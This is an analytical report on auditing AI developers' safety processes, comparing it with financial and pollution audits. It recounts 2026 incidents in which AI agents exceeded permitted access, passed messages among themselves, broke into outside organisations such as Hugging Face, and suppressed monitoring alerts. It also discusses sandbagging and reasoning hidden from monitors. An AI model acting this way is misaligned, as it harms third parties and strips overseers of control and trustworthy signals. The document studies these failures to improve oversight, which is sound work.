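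Power argues that a favourable audit opinion can reassure people while giving them little knowledge of the work. Staff may keep the audit separate from their actual work, or change that work to suit the auditor even when this makes it worse. When something goes wrong, people tend to blame the particular auditor and demand more auditing, so few ask whether auditing can provide the assurance they want.

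The usual pollution audits in Gujarat fit this description well, because they kept reporting acceptable readings while most plants exceeded the particulate limit. The audits that the PCAOB found deficient fit it in part, because investors received opinions that the evidence did not support, even where the accounts were correct. The safety audits studied by Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae also fit it in part, because most of the resulting corrective actions concerned documents.

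But the reformed audits in Gujarat are evidence against a general version of the argument. Auditors measured the same emissions with the same methods, and once their incentives changed, they produced accurate information and the plants polluted less. Power's earlier pamphlet, *The Audit Explosion* (1994), described an alternative style of control that relied more on trust and local knowledge. The Gujarat reform instead put more distance between the auditors and the plants, and relied less on trust in the auditors.

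Power's criticism is harder to answer when nobody can take a second measurement. An engineer can put another probe in a chimney, but no instrument shows whether a company was right to release a product. Reviewers can judge such a decision only by its reasoning and records, and an organisation can learn to produce good records. Power's argument is also hard to disprove, because a favourable audit can count as false comfort and a critical one as a ritual that changes nothing. It can be tested only when someone measures the work independently, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

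The PCAOB may soon provide another test. Its chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspectors to focus mainly on each firm's system of quality control and use individual audit files to confirm how it works in practice. He argues that "audit quality is produced by systems, not by isolated engagements", as quoted in Accounting Today's *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspection program*. He has a good case, because one weakness in a firm's training or supervision can affect hundreds of audits.

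It is also the kind of move Power warned about, because inspectors would be checking how a firm checks its auditors, who check a company's controls. Logothetis intends to keep a baseline of traditional file reviews, but says the number of files will change. If the number falls too far, inspectors will have little evidence of whether firms with well-documented quality systems do better audits.

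## How are frontier AI developers' safety processes checked now, and what did the incidents of 2026 show?

Most outside checks on frontier AI developers test a model. Only a few examine the processes around it, such as who monitors it during testing and who can stop it. The difference became important in 2026, when models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' computers. Both companies have published accounts of what went wrong, so the processes that failed can be compared with the ones that outsiders had checked.

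### Checks on models and checks on processes

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that support or add to the company's claims about the models' capabilities and safeguards. The evaluator gives the model questions or tasks, often just before release, and analyses its responses.

These tests are often rushed. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes an evaluator who says the usual notice is 10 to 14 days. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed to five business days for testing OpenAI's Astra model and received four. Under a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. The short deadline made SecureBio's assessment narrower as well as shallower.

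Giving evaluators more time would not solve every problem. Evaluators worry that models behave differently when they detect that they are being observed, and that models increasingly recognise tests. A longer test also would not show whether anyone at the company would notice if the model misbehaved overnight.

Developers also have their own reviewers. In its technical report on the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, OpenAI names two bodies that reviewed the investigation and repairs. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across OpenAI, oversees the company's safety framework and makes recommendations to management. Because it does not report to the board, it is not an internal audit function in the sense used here. The Safety and Security Committee is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board and provides independent oversight. It is in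 the right position, but it needs auditors to test controls for it, as a refinery's board would.

The nonprofit METR checks AI developers from the outside in several ways. It reviews the reports in which Anthropic argues that the risk from its models is low. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use and monitor AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. METR's *Featured Research* also lists a March 2026 exercise in which METR played the attacker against Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents.

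| Check | What it mainly examines |
|---|---|
| Outside test before release | A model |
| Review of a risk report | An argument about a model, including some of the controls around it |
| METR's assessment of four developers | How each company uses and monitors its own models |
| METR's attack on Anthropic's monitoring | One control |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Models, safeguards and the safety framework |

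A security certification can also examine a process, but its value depends on which systems it covers. A certificate that covered only the systems holding customer data could have stayed accurate throughout the Hugging Face incident, which according to OpenAI did not affect customer data. The failures were in the research systems where OpenAI trains and tests models.

### What METR saw, and what Anthropic told it

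Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the company's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. They defined sabotage as a model acting against its developer's wishes in a way that contributes to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with a review by its own staff and one by METR.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gives an unusually full account of its evidence. METR began the review on 20 August and published it ten weeks later. METR had the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, sample data from Anthropic's tests for misbehaviour, and the internal evidence for an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not reached a dangerous level of autonomy.

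For much of the rest, METR relied on Anthropic's answers. It gave the company a checklist of ten assumptions to confirm, one of which was that the model had not appeared to underperform on purpose during training. It then asked for more detail on five matters.

| Matter | METR's evidence |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's argument | Read in full |
| Results of tests for misbehaviour | Sample data that Anthropic supplied |
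| How much computing the newer model used compared with earlier ones | Anthropic's estimates, which METR could not verify directly |
| Whether staff had reported breaches of the safety framework | Anthropic's statement that it had received no such reports about sabotage |
| Whether the checklist answers were right | An interview with one employee, who had not seen the answers |

In the PCAOB's terms, this was mostly reading and asking. METR considered testing Anthropic's monitors on its own collection of transcripts from misbehaving models, which would have been closer to repeating the control. After consulting Anthropic's researchers, it decided the examples were too unlike the behaviour the monitors were meant to detect.

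Interviewing employees was a good idea, because an employee who has not seen the official answers cannot repeat them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat system, and METR could also approach other staff privately. But METR had completed only one interview by the time it published. If one in five relevant employees had known something that contradicted the official answers, a single interview would have had an 80% chance of missing it.

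#### An answer that changed

One follow-up question showed why even an honest answer is weak evidence. METR asked whether training had put pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. A model penalised in training for writing down bad intentions may stop writing them down but still have them, which would falsely reassure anyone monitoring its reasoning.

Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR chose its five follow-up questions because they mattered, so this result does not imply that a fifth of all the answers were wrong. But Anthropic was cooperating and still did not know its own training process well enough to give a reliable first answer. A company that wanted to mislead METR could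 easily have done so with answers that METR could not check.

METR's questions improved the report. An earlier version of METR's review raised 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the final version raised 3 significant and 9 minor. METR still thought that Opus 4 might recognise tests without revealing this in its written reasoning, which would make the test results less reliable. But it agreed that the risk was low, partly because the model was not very capable, a reason that weakens as models become more capable.

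Two of METR's recommendations concerned processes. It advised Anthropic to put more effort into finding and recording incidents, because a company's statement that "we found no concerning incidents" is persuasive only if the company has looked for them. It also suggested testing the monitors on incidents that people had already identified.

METR has reviewed later reports in a similar way. When it reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave it the five passages missing from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR (2026). Anthropic revised the report during the review, so METR reviewed the versions of 11 February and 3 March separately. METR also promised another update if changes to the public version affected its opinions. This is a sensible way to handle a changing report, but it doesn't cover changes in the company's practices.

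### Four companies in one assessment

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* comes closer to a process audit. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and told METR how it used and monitored them. METR intended to repeat the exercise periodically instead of waiting for the next model release, which is useful because a developer can run a model internally for months without releasing it.

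METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months.

The findings cover the four weeks to 16 March 2026, and METR published them nine weeks later, on 19 May. During May and June, OpenAI began training several new research models, one of which was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. METR could not have tested that model in March, but METR's general warning was sound and was public almost eight weeks before the break-in.

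METR acknowledges the arrangement's limits. Any company could have left the pilot without METR revealing it, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. Companies could also remove non-public information about themselves. METR set a relatively high bar for challenging these cuts, and disclosed a cut only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, partly because it needs good relations with the companies.

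### What happened in 2026

The table compares when the main incidents occurred with when the developers found and disclosed them.

| Incident | Occurred | Developer found it | Developer disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models entered the systems of three outside organisations | From April | In a review that began on 23 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI's agents exchanged unauthorised messages and reached the internet | From May | In part in late May, and again on 27 June | August |
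| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 21 July |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta also said its models had hacked real systems during testing. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions another case that came to light that year, the hacking of an Australian government website.

#### OpenAI's missed warnings

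OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards so the results would show the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and some forbidden internet access.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to one of the evaluations and to the message board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' activity caused an outage in an internal service, responders opened a security incident. They found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the known weaknesses. The evaluations resumed on 7 July. By 8 July agents were online again, and on 11 July they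 began extracting confidential data from Hugging Face's servers.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders handling the July response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Two groups of staff had already seen it. Similarly, the operators on Piper Alpha knew about the permit for the pump but not the one for its valve.

KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without help. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data. OpenAI's staff did not connect the attack to their evaluation until 20 July, after an alert about something else.

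Monitoring was the second process that failed. OpenAI used software to read the chains of thought in many of its large training runs and in a significant majority of its staff's use of coding agents, but not in the evaluations involved in the incident. Coverage measured by hours of use might therefore have looked high even though it left out capable models that were practising attacks with reduced safeguards.

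OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may well be true, but the company also says it used what it learned from the incident to improve its detection of this behaviour. Detecting this incident is therefore weaker evidence that the monitoring works than detecting a new one would be.

OpenAI had tested the isolated environment before the incident, but it now says that establishing a security guarantee once is not enough, because production systems change rapidly and several unrelated changes over days or weeks can combine to open a gap. An annual audit could not have kept up with such changes. Even a monthly audit could not have caught the break-in while it was happening, because only three days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the first disclosure of Hugging Face's data. An auditor can do more by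 testing whether the company's own alarms work and whether staff respond to them.

OpenAI has since changed its rules for responding to alerts. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should now pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also defining who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. These are mostly improvements in design, and whether they operate as intended will depend on whether tired staff follow them when an alert would interrupt an expensive experiment.

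#### Anthropic's late discovery

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the immediate cause was a misconfiguration in an evaluation environment that an outside firm ran. The company called the incidents "a failure of operational security", according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, and also blamed the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

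The earliest incident went unnoticed for about three months. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, points out that the company began reviewing its transcripts two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and argues that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic might have found them later in another way, but the evidence had been in its transcripts since April, and the company did not search them until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to.

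As with the idle shutdown valve, the average delay is half the interval between checks, so a three-month delay is about what one would expect if transcripts were read every six months. Anthropic disclosed the incidents within a week of starting to look, so the delay came from waiting to check the transcripts.

Anthropic's model tests did not make up for the missing process. Anthropic says its auditing before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe, meaning behaviour this far from what the developer intended. It has since added tests based on the incidents, including a faulty task with no legitimate solution. These should help with similar cases, but like OSHA's questions after Texas City, they were designed around failures that had already happened.

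Outside testers can have the same trouble. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's tests, in which testers had deliberately given the model internet access. An auditor who examines only the developer's laboratory would miss both this incident and the outside firm's misconfigured environment.

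### Would a January checklist have covered these failures?

An auditor writing a checklist in January 2026 could reasonably have written the first four questions below from existing material, but probably not the last. Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report had listed nine ways that a model's actions could lead to catastrophe, including unauthorised copies of a model running inside the company. METR had recommended better incident records and tests of monitors.

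| What went wrong | Question for January | What the auditor might have learned |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitors did not run on the evaluations | Which agents work without monitoring? | That evaluations were a gap, if they already were |
| OpenAI's staff saw warnings but let testing continue | Who can stop a test, and when did anyone last do so? | Whether staff had clear rules for stopping |
| An outside firm's environment had internet access | Who has checked the supplier's environment from inside? | Whether anyone made such checks, but nothing about later changes |
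| Anthropic took three months to find its first incident | How soon does someone review a finished test? | That a long delay was possible |
| Agents in separate tests worked together | Can agents in separate tests communicate? | Possibly nothing, since few would have thought to ask |

The first four questions would suit any dangerous site. At a refinery, for example, an auditor would ask which units have no alarms, who can shut them down, and who checks the contractors. The fifth question requires someone to imagine a new kind of accident. OpenAI dates the first message on the board to May, so an auditor in January could not have found a record of it.

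A checklist based on model tests would have done worse, because the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in did not exist in January. A finding that nobody had clear authority to stop an evaluation would still have been useful in June, whichever model the company was testing.

These questions are easy to choose in hindsight. A real list in January might have contained a hundred others, many about dangers that never materialised, and an auditor with two weeks might have asked about evaluations in only one interview. The answers would also have helped only if managers had acted on them. OpenAI's staff had specific, accurate warnings in May and June and did not stop the tests, so a more general warning from an auditor in January might not have stopped them either.

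#### Who has examined the response?

OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate quickly. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent a total of six days at OpenAI trying to understand how the agents had behaved.

Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers 26 June to 13 July, which leaves out the first warning, in late May. OpenAI is itself reviewing why staff did not escalate the warnings. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate the main findings, but it worked for OpenAI's lawyers. So the independent investigators concentrated on the models, while OpenAI kept the main responsibility for examining its own decisions.

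METR has urged companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation, according to The Decoder. A shared log would also help auditors choose what to examine, as long as a company with thorough records did not look worse than one that recorded little.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. He alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to declare OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance and order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

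In the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, Bonta's office says the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. According to ITPro, he alleges that the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. His office, which subpoenaed OpenAI in September, also says the full extent of the problem is unknown because the company has not answered its detailed questions.

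OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out one company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions.

No court has ruled on these allegations. The figure of 80 is also hard to interpret without a definition of an incident or the number of tests in which one could have happened. A company that reads every transcript will find more incidents than one that reads few, just as the refinery that reported the most leaks may have done so partly because its staff were the most diligent. Even so, 80 incidents would make it difficult to treat what happened at Hugging Face as an isolated accident.

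In the complaint, Bonta notes that in October OpenAI reported discovering that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If so, an auditor cannot infer from a lack of alerts that nothing happened. The auditor would need to compare the alert log with a record that the agents could not alter.

### Evaluators inside the companies

After the summer's incidents, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. An embedded evaluator has access close to an employee's and can watch a model during training instead of receiving it a few days before release. This could make outside checks much deeper and more timely, since an evaluator who is present when a procedure changes can review the change without waiting for the next audit.

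#### Four evaluators at OpenAI

In November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, which it linked to its commitments under a voluntary accord with the White House. Depending on their task, the evaluators can see unfinished versions of models, source code, training and test data, and monitoring systems, and can talk to the researchers responsible. ITPro describes their assignments:

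| Evaluator | Assignment | Model or process? |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Both |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage in which the model learns from rewards | Both |
| Transluce | What OpenAI's own alignment tests miss | A process for testing models |
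| Goodfire | How models work internally during training | Mainly the model |

Transluce's task is unusual because it checks OpenAI's tests. If those tests miss a kind of misbehaviour, every favourable result based on them is less reassuring, and more testing with the same questions would not reveal the gap.

None of the four assignments is mainly about how staff respond to a warning, although that was where OpenAI's process failed in May and June. Apollo's comes closest, because Apollo has access to flagged behaviour and records of interventions, which it could use to find cases where a monitor raised an alert and nobody acted. OpenAI calls this work a first phase, so later evaluators may examine staff responses more directly.

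#### Accenture and the dispute over independence

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator in mid-September. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide) reports that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work, and that the evaluators can observe training, speak with staff and examine how Anthropic builds and deploys models. Anthropic pays for the work directly, but it is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

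Accenture already had a large commercial interest in Anthropic's success. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that it would form a joint business group with Accenture to promote Anthropic's products to companies, and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. If Accenture's evaluators reported that Claude was unsafe, they could hurt their employer's sales and lose the evaluation contract.

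A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Anthropic accepts that nobody has settled the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding. It did not respond to NPR's request for comment, and Accenture referred NPR to press releases that did not address the possible conflict of interest.

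The evaluators have the stronger argument on this point. Accenture's staff may be entirely honest, but some of the pollution auditors in Gujarat became honest after their pay stopped depending on the plants. A separate evaluation team may reduce the pressure on individuals, but the firm still profits when Anthropic does well.

Refusing payment does not make an evaluator fully independent. METR takes no money from AI companies for its risk assessments, but it relies on them for access to unreleased models and for free computing power. It acknowledges that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It also shares a building with employees of some AI companies, and some of its staff have close personal relationships with people who work at those companies.

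Some of these ties are hard to avoid in such a small field. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that anyone with enough expertise has probably come into contact with the companies during their career. An auditor from outside the industry might have no conflicts but not know where to look for problems, like the inspectors at Anacortes who lacked training in metallurgy.

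Gujarat's central fund would solve only part of the problem, because a developer can still decide which evaluators to admit. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies have "all the bargaining power". An evaluator that needs the developer to invite it back has some reason to be tactful, whoever pays for its work.

#### Who controls publication?

An embedded evaluator may see a great deal and be able to publish little of it. METR's past arrangements have given companies different amounts of influence over the final text:

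| METR's work | What the company could do before publication |
|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's sabotage report, 2025 | Review the text under a confidentiality agreement; it made no changes |
| *Frontier Risk Report*, May 2026 | Withdraw silently or redact its own information, but not veto the report |
| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | Redact information; METR attests that it has noted any important redactions |
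| Summary of tests on Claude Opus 5.5, 2026 | Review and edit the summary, with METR approving the final text |

METR considered the *Frontier Risk Report* a meaningful improvement over earlier agreements that required a company's approval, but the later arrangement for Opus 5.5 again let Anthropic influence the wording. Some review is reasonable because a report could expose a security weakness or a trade secret. However, readers cannot tell whether a cut was justified or merely convenient for the company without help from someone who has seen both versions.

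METR's redaction statements are a practical answer to this. The evaluator tells readers in one sentence whether the company removed anything important to the conclusions. The statement reveals none of the company's secrets, and an evaluator who could not honestly sign it would have to say so or leave it out, which readers would notice. It covers only what the evaluator saw, so the report should also list what the evaluator asked for and did not get.

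Goodfire reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish findings. Problems may be fixed sooner because the people who can fix them hear about them first. But this arrangement also makes Goodfire partly a member of the team whose work it studies. If its advice shapes how OpenAI trains a model, someone else should judge whether the training worked.

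## How should a frontier AI developer's internal audit be scoped, tested and timed?

The outside evaluators now working at OpenAI and Anthropic mostly study models and the tools used to monitor them. None is mainly responsible for telling the board whether staff would stop a dangerous test. In most large companies, internal audit would do that job, and researchers have proposed in some detail how an AI developer could set it up. They made these proposals before the incidents of 2026, which tested several of their assumptions.

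### The case for an internal audit function

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, starts from the board's weak position. Non-executive directors work part time and learn about risk mainly from the executives they are supposed to oversee, who may tell them what they want to hear. If a chief risk officer reports that a model's risk is low, a head of internal audit can warn the board if the method behind that estimate is flawed.

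Many listed companies divide this work under the Three Lines Model. At an AI developer, the first line would be the teams that train and release models, and the second would be the safety and security staff who support and challenge them. Internal auditors are the third line and have no operational role. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group fits best in the second line.

Schuett expects internal auditors to be useful in three ways. First, they could find safety practices that don't work. For instance, a developer may never test for a certain capability, or researchers who want to release a model may play down a worrying result. Auditors could examine how the company chooses its tests and sit in on discussions of the results. Second, they could give the board more accurate information. Schuett cites OpenAI's board, which dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in 2023, reportedly because directors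 felt he had withheld information. Schuett doubts, however, that anyone can say what an audit function would have changed. Third, an engineer who fears dismissal could take a concern to the auditors, who are outside the engineer's chain of command but can still keep the company's secrets.

He also describes the drawbacks. Audits slow people down, and a serious finding could delay a release by weeks or months, although he thinks the delay could be in the company's own interest. Senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper. Few people know both auditing and AI. Audit methods for frontier AI may also become outdated quickly, because the risks and the safety practices both keep changing.

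The evidence that internal audit is beneficial comes from other industries. Studies that Schuett cites associate it with stronger controls, less fraud and better financial performance, but this may be because well-run companies are more willing to pay for good auditors. When he wrote, no frontier developer appeared to have an internal audit function, so nobody could study its effects there.

### Three layers and four kinds of information

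Gomez and colleagues turn Schuett's argument into a design. They divide what auditors could examine into three layers and rate how quickly findings about each go out of date:

| Layer | Example of a question | How quickly findings age | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Do the company's tests reveal what the model can really do? | Fast | High |
| System | Would staff notice misuse, and could they contain it? | Medium | Medium |
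| Governance | Who can approve a release, and what do they know when they do? | Slowly | Low |

An audit that covers only one layer of a developer's safety processes can mislead. Even good safeguards on a model are useless if someone steals a copy and removes them. An audit of monitoring can show whether staff would notice someone getting around the safeguards, but not how often people succeed. Governance can look sound while the controls beneath it fail. In 2017, the credit-reporting company Equifax had documented risk registers and incident policies, but attackers exploited a known software flaw that it had left unpatched.

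To decide what to audit, Gomez and colleagues trace how each catastrophe could happen and list the controls along the way. For a cyberattack by an outsider using the company's model, these include the test for the model's hacking ability, the filter on its answers, the monitoring of its users and the team that responds to misuse. Like the accident-first method used in chemical plants, this approach can miss the controls for accidents that nobody listed. The paper's sample risk register, offered only as an illustration, has five entries, and none is about agents breaking out of a test.

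How much the auditors can conclude depends on what the company lets them see. Gomez and colleagues distinguish four kinds of information, which for an evaluation sandbox (an isolated environment for testing a model) might be:

- structural: the chart showing who is responsible for the sandbox;
- procedural: its network design and the written rules for using it;
- operational: incident records and interviews with the people who run tests;
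- technical: the live network settings and the logs.

With only the first two, an auditor can judge the sandbox's design but can't confirm that the sandbox works in practice. Technical information is the most valuable for testing and the most dangerous to leak. Companies can reduce the danger by having auditors work in a sealed room with no outside connection, or by limiting how much they can see and for how long. OpenAI set such limits when it let Apollo Research examine the hidden reasoning of two models. If the company still refuses access, Gomez and colleagues say the auditors should give only limited assurance and explain what they could not see.

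They favour employing a head of internal audit and hiring outside specialists for particular jobs. The head can keep the most sensitive material inside the company and reassign people quickly. Auditors recruited from the company's own safety teams would bring expertise, but they should not audit controls they recently helped to build. A developer can also start with outside auditors and change later. The British bank Monzo outsourced all its internal auditing in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

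### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues are concerned with external audits, and propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how far to rely on one. The levels differ mainly in what the auditors check for themselves and what they take on trust:

| Level | Duration | What auditors can see | What they still take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One system, with some internal documents | Most of what the company tells them |
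| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Several systems, samples of logs, records of decisions and incidents, staff in several departments | That the samples are typical and nobody is actively deceiving them |
| AAL-3, high | Years | Any system, process or decision | That their monitoring tools work and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything, with tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | That nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks |

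They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. Their cost estimates, which they call highly uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for AAL-3 and AAL-4.

An AAL-1 audit would probably have missed the process failures of 2026, because it examines one system and the decisions about it. An AAL-2 auditor would have interviewed staff and read incident records, and so might have learned that nobody had clear authority to stop an evaluation.

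Internal auditors could usefully adopt the last column of the table, because they may have the right to see everything and still not have looked. If they check who has access to a model only by reading the policy and interviewing the manager responsible, their evidence is no better than AAL-1, and the board should know that.

### Are insiders independent enough?

In a footnote, Brundage and colleagues reject internal audit as a substitute for outside auditing. They accept that internal auditors can have some independence from product teams, but consider them "insufficiently independent to provide credible assurance" on their own. The company pays these auditors' salaries, and a critical report could delay a product that their colleagues' jobs and the value of their own shares depend on.

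The best argument for internal auditors is that outsiders often see too little. Internal auditors work on the company's secure network, so they can examine sensitive material without taking it elsewhere. They also stay after the audit ends, which, according to Gomez and colleagues, helps them learn how safety processes work in practice and follow repairs over time. METR had completed one staff interview when it published its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, whereas an internal auditor could talk to people every week. Under professional standards, any internal auditor should have from the start roughly the access that makes AAL-3 so hard for outsiders.

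The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because internal and external auditors serve different readers. A board that employs its own auditors needs them to find out what is going wrong, and access matters most for that. People outside the company have no reason to trust a favourable report from its employees, however thorough it is. Schuett also calls external assurance an important complement, because managers may capture the internal auditors.

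An outside firm could repeat a random share of the internal auditors' tests, as engineers did with pollution readings in Gujarat. This would require much less access than a complete external audit. It would work only if the outside firm chose which tests to repeat and reported the results directly to the board. It would reveal little about subjects the internal auditors never examined, so the firm should reserve some time for those.

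### Conclusions that lapse

Most audit reports include a date but not the conditions under which they expire, so readers have to guess when to stop relying on them. Brundage and colleagues propose that each conclusion list what it depends on, such as the model version, its safety settings and the way users reach it. If one of these changed materially, the conclusion would automatically lapse until someone reviewed it. Auditors would examine things that change quickly more often, and slow-changing ones such as safety culture once or twice a year.

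*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) finds a precedent in DO-330, an aviation standard for the software tools that engineers use to build and check aircraft systems. Under DO-330, earlier approval lapses after certain changes unless the applicant shows that it still holds. The paper proposes that AI governance documents state which events end their validity, the date on which it ends regardless, and who must start the review. By the paper's strict criteria, no current AI governance document does all of this.

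The date is there to catch changes that nobody noticed. Under *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, staff similarly review evidence when its period ends or when something it depends on changes, whichever comes first, but they don't have to keep rerunning every test. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) includes newly reported attack methods among the events that call for reassessment.

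The auditors' own tools can also change. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), which deals with organisations that use another company's model, advises them to record the test instructions, their version and the scoring rules. Otherwise, when the results change, nobody can tell whether the model changed or the measurement did. A developer that uses one model to monitor another needs the same records for both models.

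These are proposals, and nobody has shown that letting conclusions lapse makes a company safer. The board may also see expired conclusions so often that it stops caring about them. If a report has five conclusions, each lapses an average of 53 days after it was last renewed, and renewal takes two weeks, then each will be current 79% of the time. If they lapse independently, all five will be current only 31% of the time. Brundage and colleagues warn auditors against overreacting to changes, but acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large a change in capability should count.

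When an audit conclusion lapses, not all work has to stop. Existing work might continue under closer watch, and the only restriction might be that managers could not use the old conclusion to approve anything new.

### Did the layers age as expected in 2026?

Companies also rewrite their governance frameworks, which were supposed to be stable. Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026. By August, OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. An auditor who had confirmed in January that either company followed its framework would then have had to check which commitments remained.

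OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the April 2025 revision, which came 16 months after the original and 16 months before the latest rewrite. If each revision is a material change, the ageing model implies that a yearly audit's findings about the framework are current about 70% of the time. Governance therefore ages more slowly than models do, but the board would still have out-of-date findings about 30% of the time.

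Some of the decision-making structure beneath the framework has changed less than the framework itself. In 2025, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group made recommendations and management made the final decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The group still had a reviewing role in November 2026. The ratings by Gomez and colleagues mainly concern decision-making authority, so they may be right about that but too optimistic about the rules the decision-makers apply. An audit report should give separate expiry conditions for its findings on decision-making authority and its findings on the rules.

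The system layer changed faster than its medium rating suggests. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists controls that OpenAI began introducing while it developed Astra, including isolated test environments, tighter limits on networks and tools, stronger protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model) and more monitoring. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had also disconnected the systems that train its frontier models from the live internet. Probably few, if any, findings from the spring about OpenAI's sandboxes would still have been safe to rely on.

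These changes arrived together after an incident, and OpenAI held back some work until it met the new requirements. Amelia Glaese, its vice-president of research and safety, said people could not proceed until then, however long it took (Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). An internal auditor could test the new controls during such a pause, before managers restart the work and are again under pressure to keep it running.

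### How often would findings be current?

OpenAI's six main model releases from 11 December 2025 to 3 September 2026 came about 53 days apart on average. The older estimate was about 110 days. If every release were a material change, the share of time that findings were current would be:

| Time between audits | A release every 53 days | A release every 110 days |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 15% | 29% |
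| Three months | 48% | 68% |
| One month | 76% | 87% |

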